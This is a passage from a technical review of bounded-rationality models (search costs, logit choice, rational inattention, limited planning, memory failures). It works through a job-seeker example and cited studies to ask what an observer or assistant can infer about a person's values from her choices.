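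An assistant that assumes people overlook options can explain away any refusal. If Maria turns down job A again, the assistant can decide that she didn't read the advert properly. Unless it specifies in advance what would count as a real refusal, nothing she does can show that she dislikes the job.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a method that carries a similar risk. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and they give the choice a weight of

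1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the point at which the weight falls to one half and k is how sharply it falls. When they trained language models on data full of biased choices, this method made the models less likely to prefer biased answers.

The test questions had answers that could be treated as correct. For example, a woman can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. The values of k and θ were also chosen using examples with known answers. Maria's dislike of night work can't be checked against a correct answer. If A pays much more than B, a language model might label her refusal of A as biased and give it little weight. The method could then discard the only evidence that she dislikes the job, though it would not reverse her choice.

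### Showing the option and watching again

An assistant doesn't have to decide at once whether Maria overlooked A or dislikes it. Suppose B is worth 8 to her. If she overlooked A, it is worth 10, and if she dislikes it, it is worth 0. Reading the advert would cost her 0.5. The assistant can leave her with B, switch her to A or show her the advert for A and let her decide:

| Action | Change in payoff if she overlooked A | Change in payoff if she dislikes A |
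|---|---|---|
| Leave her with B | 0 | 0 |
| Switch her to A | +2 | −8 |
| Show her the advert | +1.5 | −0.5 |

If q is the probability that she overlooked A, her average gain is 10q − 8 from being switched to A and 2q − 0.5 from being shown the advert. Showing the advert is therefore best when q is between 25% and about 94%. The assistant should switch her without asking only if it is almost certain that she overlooked A, because a mistaken switch would harm her far more than an unnecessary advert.

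The assistant can also use Maria's response to judge which explanation is more likely. Suppose it starts with q at 50% and puts A at the top of the first page, and that Maria will take A if she reads the advert and likes it. If she reads adverts in that position 90% of the time and still doesn't take A, q falls to 9%, and the assistant should stop showing her the advert. If she reads them only half the time, q falls to 33% the first time she doesn't take A and 20% the second, so the assistant should show her the advert once more before giving up. If the assistant had a record of whether she opened the advert, it wouldn't have to guess.

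But Maria may open the advert and still find it too complicated to judge. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a computer program, which the user can accept or reject. The probability that the user accepts is

σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)]),

where σ is the logistic function, ΔV is how much better the change would make the work, and d is how far it departs from the current version. The function g converts this distance into difficulty, ρ is how strongly difficulty puts the user off, and κ is how decisively she responds. A user may reject an excellent suggestion because it would take too long to check.

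Zhu and colleagues prove that the suggestion most informative about ρ is one the user will probably reject. In their example, the user has an even chance of accepting a suggestion at a distance of 2, but only about a 17% chance of accepting the most informative one, at a distance of about 3. Small changes are easy to check, so the assistant learns little from the user's response to them about how much difficulty puts her off. In simulations, an assistant that planned ahead for what it would learn did better than simpler ones when the difficulty of checking was the main obstacle. The simulated users followed the model, so the results don't establish how well the method would work with real people.

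If Maria rejects a long advert, the assistant could therefore show her a short, accurate summary of the same job. If she accepts, she probably rejected the advert because it was hard to read. If she still says no, the assistant has better evidence that she doesn't want the job.

The assistant should keep several models of Maria only if it can find a situation where they predict different behaviour. The models "she overlooked A" and "she dislikes A" both fit her original search equally well, so watching her repeat that search on the same website would leave the assistant as uncertain as before.

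Even if Maria eventually learns about every job, her choices may reveal only her favourite. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent whose average performance approaches that of the best policy as she gains experience. In general, an observer can infer only which action the agent prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the others. Once Maria has settled on A, to learn whether she prefers B to C, an assistant has to see what she does when A isn't available.

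## Other models of bounded choice and what they let an observer infer

In Weitzman's model, Maria examines only some of her options, but she compares those perfectly. Other models limit different abilities, such as how carefully she chooses, how much she learns about each option, how far ahead she plans or how well she remembers. Several of these models can fit the same behaviour, but they differ in which of her choices count as evidence of what she values.

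### The logit model

The logit model has one parameter for every kind of mistake. The probability that Maria takes option a is

P(a) = exp(βv(a)) / Σ exp(βv(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b in her choice set. The number β is the inverse of the *temperature*, a term from physics. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she takes the best option more and more reliably. Many researchers therefore treat β as a measure of effort or skill. With jobs A, B and C worth 10, 8 and 5, the formula gives:

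| β | Takes A | Takes B | Takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | Almost 0% |

Less effort makes the three probabilities more equal, but A is always the most likely choice unless β is 0. The model therefore can't describe a woman who takes B every time because she reads only the first page. An observer who knew her true values and fitted β to her choices would get about 0.08. The observer would conclude that she chooses almost at random, although her behaviour is completely predictable.

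The observer usually has to infer the values too. The log-odds of taking A over B are β(v(A) − v(B)), so the observer can learn only the product of β and the difference in value from the choices. Maria may care a lot about the difference but choose carelessly, or care a little and choose carefully. The observer can separate these explanations only by fixing the scale of the values, for example with sums of money.

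An exponential is never zero, so the model gives every option some chance of being chosen, including ones that have never occurred to Maria. Suppose the observer's list of options includes retraining as a nurse, which she has never thought of. The longer she goes without doing it, the lower the observer's estimate of its value to her falls, without limit. If the observer leaves nursing off the list, the observer can infer nothing from her choices about how much she values it.

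In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay describe two standard justifications for the formula. The first is that people judge each option with a random error that follows the extreme value distribution. Matějka and McKay note that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why it should. The second is Duncan Luce's assumption that the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available. Gérard Debreu objected that this assumption fails when options are duplicates. If Maria is equally likely to take either of two jobs, and one employer posts the same advert twice, the model raises her chance of taking that employer's job from a half to two thirds.

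Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, raise an objection that matters more for inferring values. In the logit model, the chance of taking an action depends on how good the action is, but not on how hard it is to work out its value. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the route there is easy to find, but the logit model can't explain why it goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to find but not longer.

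### Rational inattention

In *rational inattention*, a theory proposed by the economist Christopher Sims, people decide what to learn, and how much, before they choose. They can learn a little about one option and a lot about another, whereas Pandora learns either everything about a box or nothing.

The usual version measures information by *entropy*. If a person gives probability pₖ to each possible state of the world k, the entropy of her beliefs is

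H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Her entropy is highest when all the states seem equally likely, and zero when she is certain. The model subtracts from her payoff λ times the average amount by which information reduces her entropy. Matějka and McKay motivate this by imagining that she asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers her payoff.

They show that if option i is worth vᵢ, the best way to learn and choose leads her to take it with probability

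Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/λ).

The weight Pᵢ⁰ is her average probability of choosing option i across everything she thinks might be true. It depends on her beliefs and on λ, but not on the option's actual value this time. If she can't tell the options apart before she gathers information, the weights are equal and the formula becomes the logit model with 1/λ in place of β, so the temperature is the utility she gives up per unit of information.

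For a new example, suppose Maria has a job worth 6 and the idea of nursing has now occurred to her. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it would suit her and be worth 10, and a 70% chance that it would be worth 0. The model gives:

| Cost of information λ | Retrains if nursing would suit her | Retrains if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 66% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 29% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

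Finding out for certain would cost Maria 0.61λ and gain her 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average, so if she had to learn everything or nothing, she would give up on nursing once λ passed about 2. Because she can settle for a rough idea, she keeps looking into nursing until λ reaches about 3.8.

To see what an observer can recover, take the log-odds of two options:

log(Pᵢ(v)/Pⱼ(v)) = log(Pᵢ⁰/Pⱼ⁰) + (vᵢ − vⱼ)/λ.

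The first term on the right is a bias toward or against nursing that comes from her beliefs, and the second reflects the values. When λ is 2 and nursing would suit her, the log-odds that she retrains are 0.65. An observer who used the plain logit model with the right λ would infer that nursing is worth only 1.3 more to her than her present job. But she retrains only 21% of the time on average, which makes the first term −1.35. Subtracting that from 0.65 leaves 2, and multiplying by λ gives the true difference of 4.

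This correction requires data on how often she makes each choice in each state of the world. An experimenter can collect such data by setting the state and repeating the choice many times, but Maria may decide on a career only once or twice. With data of this kind on at least three options that people sometimes choose, an observer can test the formula without knowing their values or beliefs. Matějka and McKay prove that the data fit it exactly when they meet two conditions:

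- The relative odds of two options don't change when only the outcome of a third option changes.
- If two options lead to the same outcome, their relative odds don't depend on what that outcome is.

The model also avoids Debreu's objection, because someone who knows that two options are duplicates ignores one of them. In an example from Matějka and McKay, a traveller can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train, and each bus has an even chance of being fast. If she knows that the buses are equally fast, she needs to learn about only one of them. If she knows that exactly one is fast and that it will beat the train, she concentrates on finding out which one. An observer who knew the odds for each bus, but not how she thought the buses' speeds were related, couldn't predict what she would learn.

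### Options that aren't worth learning about

In the last row of the nursing table, Maria never retrains, even if nursing would suit her. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, show when this happens. Using her beliefs to take the average, a person never takes option a if

E[exp(vₐ/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(v_b/λ)] < 1,

where P(b) is how often she takes each of the options she does consider. In the nursing example, the left side is 0.3 exp(4/λ) + 0.7 exp(−6/λ), which falls below 1 when λ is above about 3.8. Consideration sets therefore follow from the cost of information, without a separate assumption about which options people notice.

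In one of their examples, a person knows that exactly one of ten options is worth 1 and that the rest are worth 0. Each option is 20% less likely than the one before to be the good one, and λ is 1. Their formula gives:

| Option | Chance that it is the good one | How often she takes it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 54% |
| Second | 18% | 32% |
| Third | 14% | 14% |
| Fourth | 11% | 0% |
| Fifth to tenth | 34% in total | 0% |

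She never takes the good option in the 45% of cases where it is fourth or later. She also makes mistakes among the first three, and the option she takes is the good one only 31% of the time. The good option is worth the same to her in any position, but an observer who applied the plain logit model to these frequencies would conclude that she likes the first option best and dislikes most of the others.

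As learning gets easier, a person can become less likely to choose an option and then more likely again. In another example, a safe option is worth 5.5, and each of five risky options has an even chance of being worth 10 or 0, independently of the others. When λ is 30, the person always takes the safe option. At 20 she sometimes takes it, at 2 she never does, and at 1 she sometimes does again. She takes it at high λ to avoid the effort of learning, and at low λ, when learning is easy, because she has found that all the risky options are probably bad. An observer who saw her take it could not tell from that choice alone whether she was well informed or hardly informed.

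When the options' values are independent, a person considers those for which the average of exp(v/λ) is above some cut-off. No such ranking works when the values are related, because an option may deserve attention for having a high value when the others have low values. The published version, *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019), reports that the consideration set can then be identified only "holistically", by looking at all the options together.

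Matějka and McKay point out that their decision maker is aware of every action. If she never takes one, she judged in advance that it wasn't worth learning about. An observer can infer a limit on how attractive the action seemed to her, but can infer little about what she would think of it if she knew more. The model doesn't cover people who are unaware of an option, such as a woman who has never thought of nursing.

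### What experiments on attention recover

Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, suggests that consideration sets suit choices among many simple options, and that partial information matters more when the options are few and complex. In his example, a screen shows either 47 or 53 red dots. One bet pays 20 if there are 47 and nothing otherwise, and another pays 10 if there are 53. The person knows about both bets, but unless she counts carefully she is unsure what either will pay.

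Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, test whether people gather information optimally, without assuming that the cost of information is based on entropy. The test has the same two parts as Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's method for the doctor who orders tests. One part checks the person's final actions, and the other checks what the person learned in different problems. In simple experiments, people adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory requires.

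If the observer knows what the prizes are worth, such data also put limits on the cost of attention. Suppose 47 and 53 dots are equally likely, and someone gives the right answer 70% of the time when it pays 5 and 85% of the time when it pays 20. At the lower prize, being right 85% of the time would have earned her an extra 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. She didn't make the effort, so the extra accuracy must cost at least 0.75. At the higher prize, the extra accuracy earned her 0.15 × 20 = 3, so it costs at most 3. Testing her with prizes in between would narrow the range.

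A cost proportional to entropy gives a much sharper prediction. If the prize is four times as large, the odds of a right answer should be raised to the fourth power. Odds of 7 to 3 would become about 30 to 1, so the same person should be right 97% of the time when the prize is 20. Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, found that people respond less to incentives than this cost predicts. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, also found that attention rises with incentives, but not in the way an entropy cost implies, and that a more flexible cost function fitted their data best. An observer who relies on Matějka and McKay's formula therefore assumes a cost that these experiments contradict.

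Allowing other cost functions makes values harder to recover. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, prove that for any one set of prior beliefs, a suitable information cost can reproduce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model, in which a random taste adds to each option's value. Choices made under one set of beliefs therefore can't show whether people are inattentive or fully informed with varying tastes. *Attentional Complements* gives conditions under which ordinary choice frequencies do identify a general model of inattention. It also notes that limited attention can make substitutes look like complements, which are products people want together. Marketing researchers have begun to apply the theory. Goethe University Frankfurt's *New article in Quantitative Marketing and Economics* describes a model by Sergey Turlo and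 colleagues in which consumers learn selectively about products and their attributes.

### Planning with a limited budget

Many decisions are hard because their consequences unfold over several steps. Maria may know exactly what a nursing course involves but not have worked out where it could lead. In models of limited planning, the agent thinks ahead until a budget runs out and then acts on the best plan found so far.

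Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, use such a model to infer goals. Their agent works as follows:

1. It draws a random budget, which is the largest number of situations it will explore.
2. It explores situations that seem to be on a cheap route to its goal. If f is the cost of reaching a situation plus a rough estimate of the distance left, the chance of exploring it next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ measures how random the search is.
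3. When the budget runs out, it follows its partial plan.
4. When the plan ends or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again.

In one maze, the agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent doesn't work out that it needs two more keys from elsewhere, so it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem and never reaches the gem. A human observer can still tell that the agent wanted the gem.

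The observer's algorithm keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move, and extends a plan only when the agent has reached its end. The table shows how often the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the agent's moves. The comparison is with observers who use the logit model:

| Task | Possible goals | Budget model | Logit model | Logit model with advance knowledge of the moves |
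|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary logit observer did badly in the larger tasks mainly because it had to calculate the best policy for every goal and couldn't finish. When it was given the moves in advance, it used them to decide where to concentrate its calculations, and it beat the budget model in every task. The results therefore support the budget model as a fast method of inference, but they are weak evidence that it describes planners better than the logit model does.

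Backtracking gives a clearer reason to prefer the budget model. In another maze, the agent first moves towards a yellow gem, then turns back for a key that it needs to reach the blue one. The logit observer keeps assigning the yellow gem a higher probability of being the goal because it can treat a step back as a random error, whereas the budget model treats that step as the start of a new plan. Eight people watched ten such episodes, and their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the budget model's and at 0.51 with the assisted logit observer's. This small study tested how people interpret planners, though, not how they plan. When five people did the planning, the budget model identified their goals 79% of the time in the maze with gems and 73% of the time with the blocks.

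An observer using this method has to supply a list of possible goals. If Maria's goal isn't on the list, the algorithm will pick a different one. The algorithm identifies which goal she is pursuing, but not how much she values it compared with the others.

### Inferring the budget as well as the goal

Jacob and colleagues infer rewards and budgets together. If R is the reward function and k is the number of steps for which a person thinks, the probability of action a in situation s is

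P(a|s) = Σ p(k) π(a|s; R, k).

Here p(k) is how often the person, or a group of similar people, uses a budget of k, and π describes what someone with that budget would do. The observer looks for the R and p that best explain the behaviour. This is practical for *anytime* algorithms, which can stop at any step and still give an answer, because one run up to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

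Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method predicted their next move 44% of the time, compared with 20% for the logit model, and recovered their budgets almost perfectly. They conclude that its remaining prediction errors probably came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. The method was therefore better at measuring effort than at recovering values, even though the simulated agents planned exactly as the observer assumed.

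They then applied it to people playing a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who thinks ahead may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more obviously purple. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other player will understand. The model inferred that the weakest pairs of players used words literally and that stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. But it predicted the intended colour no better than the alternatives did. When both allowed for differences in skill, its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 83.9% for a logit version.

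In chess, the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best earlier method and 42.1% for a model that imitates players without searching ahead. The pattern of budgets is good evidence that the model measures something like effort. It doesn't show that the model can recover unknown values, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, and they estimated separately how good each position was.

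Suppose Maria turns down a traineeship that pays badly now but would lead to a job she would love. She may not have thought that far ahead, or she may dislike training. An observer could move the good job closer in time and see whether she then accepts, but impatience would also explain that change. A better test would keep the timing fixed and make the consequences easier to work out, for example by describing the later job in the advert. The maze with two stars uses the same approach, changing only the difficulty of finding the route.

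### Choosing what to think about

A fixed budget limits how much a person thinks, but she can also choose what to think about. In *resource-rational* models, each thought has a cost, and she chooses the thoughts that are worth it. Let b be her current beliefs, k(c) the cost of thought c, and b′ her beliefs afterwards. The most she can expect is

W(b) = max{ max over a of E[v(a)|b], max over c of ( −k(c) + E[W(b′)] ) }.

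The agent either takes the action that looks best or thinks further. Weitzman's problem is a special case, in which each thought opens one box. In the general problem, a thought may reveal only part of an option's value or inform her estimates of several options at once, and she can take an option she hasn't thought through.

Suppose Maria's current job is worth 6 to her, and she is considering becoming a hospital nurse or a school nurse. Both careers start with the same course, which she has an even chance of being able to manage. If she can, each career has a 30% chance of being worth 12 to her and is otherwise worth 0. Thinking about the course costs 0.5, and thinking through either career costs 1.

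If hospital nursing were the only possible career, she wouldn't start thinking about the course. Once she knew she could manage the course, thinking about hospital nursing would gain her 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8 on average. Before she knows, that gain is worth only 0.4, less than the cost of thinking about the course. With both careers available, the gain rises to 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.36, which is worth 0.68 beforehand, so she does think about the course. An observer who overlooked the school career would infer that hospital nursing is worth at least 12.7 to her if it suits her, when it is actually worth 12.

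The full problem is usually too large to solve, so Gabaix and colleagues used directed cognition, a version that looks only one step ahead. Jacob and colleagues cite a 2022 study of human planning by Frederick Callaway and others as part of this tradition, and object that such models make strong assumptions about how people plan. These assumptions affect inference because the same first thought can imply different values depending on what other thoughts are possible. The observer also needs a record of what the person thought about. Experimenters can get one by hiding information that people must click to reveal, but most of Maria's thinking about her career leaves no record.

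Coming up with a new option can be one of the thoughts in the model, much like discovering a product in Greminger's model. If Maria never thinks of nursing, the model implies that she expected too little benefit from looking for new ideas, regardless of how much she would value nursing.

### False beliefs and failing memory

People also make mistakes because they misunderstand their situation. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum's *Bayesian theory of mind* infers beliefs and values together, starting from what the observer already knows about both.

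The result depends heavily on that starting point. Suppose shoppers pick up the wrong can 5% of the time. An observer who began 90% sure that Ben preferred tuna should be only 32% sure after seeing him take the anchovies. One who began 99% sure should still be 84% sure, and so would get Ben's preference right mainly because of what they already believed.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski, in *More Than Irrational*, trace false beliefs to forgetting. At each step, their simulated agent loses each memory of an important object with probability θ. It works out what is probably true from the memories it has left, and then acts almost optimally on those beliefs. The agent has to look at an object in one room of a maze and then go to the exit marked with the same object. How it behaves depends on its memory:

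| Chance of forgetting θ | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks at the object once and goes to the right exit |
| 0.4 | Looks several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Leaves, forgets and goes back to check |
| 1 | Picks an exit at random without looking |

An agent that forgets moderately looks more, but one that forgets completely doesn't look at all, because it would immediately forget what it saw. An observer who explained the last row with Weitzman's model would wrongly conclude that looking is costly or that the agent doesn't care which exit it takes.

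The observer in this study keeps many guesses about θ and about what the agent remembers, and gives more weight to those that predict each action. Its average error in estimating θ fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave alone the agents with good memories, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful ones where to go.

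These results come entirely from simulations, and the observer knew the maze, the agent's goal and how its memory failed. The method recovers beliefs and a memory limit when the agent's values are known. In Maria's job search, the observer would have to infer her values too. If she returns to the same advert several times, she may be interested in the job or may have forgotten what the advert said.

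### Valuing an action that never came up

An observer cannot use any of these models to learn directly what Maria thinks of an action she has never considered, because her behaviour contains no reaction to it. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring such values from other values the observer already knows the person holds. Most people have never had the chance to show how they feel about a scorpion in their bedroom, but we can predict their reaction from how much they value their health.

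He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference she expects o to make through a further outcome xᵢ. For example, if having flu is worth −10 to her and she believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%, the vaccine is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, apart from anything she likes or dislikes about the injection itself.

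An observer could estimate how much Maria would value nursing in the same way, using how much she cares about pay, free evenings and helping people, and what she believes nursing involves. Any of the models could supply these starting values, but their errors would carry over. An observer who had mistaken her tiredness for indifference to working hours would also misjudge how much she would value nursing. De Font-Reaulx proposes the formula but doesn't test it. He also leaves open what an assistant should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone values smoking because he thinks it is harmless.

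### How the models compare

| Model | Options the person never takes | Effect of less effort or capacity | Data the observer needs | What stays unidentified | Empirical support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly search | Those whose reservation values are too low for her to examine them | She examines fewer options, or different ones | A search log, and knowledge of beliefs or costs | Values of unexamined options, and often how good the chosen one is | People mostly take the best option they have examined, but often depart from the optimal order |
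| Satisficing | Those below her level, when a good enough one is available | A lower level, if she calculates it | Choice process data, or a known search order | How she ranks options that are good enough | Describes most stopping decisions about sums of money, but not quick choices of snacks |
| Logit | None | More random choices | Choices, and the true consideration set | Strength of preference as distinct from effort | Fits poorly when options take effort to evaluate |
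| Rational inattention | Those that don't seem worth learning about | Choices depend more on prior beliefs | Repeated choices in known states of the world | Values of ignored options, and the exact cost of information | Attention rises with incentives, but less than entropy implies |
| Limited planning | Usually none, because search or choice is partly random | Shorter plans and more backtracking | Sequences of actions, and a planning algorithm | Goals missing from the observer's list, and often the exact rewards | Plausible budgets for chess players, with small gains in prediction |
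| Choosing what to think about | Those that don't seem worth thinking about | Fewer thoughts, or different ones | A record of what she thought about | Values, if the observer doesn't know which thoughts are possible or what they cost | Students' searches are closer to a version that looks one step ahead |
| False beliefs and limited memory | None in the simulated version | More checking at first, then none | Actions, and a record of what she has seen | Values, unless the observer knows her beliefs or how her memory fails | Simulations only for the memory model |
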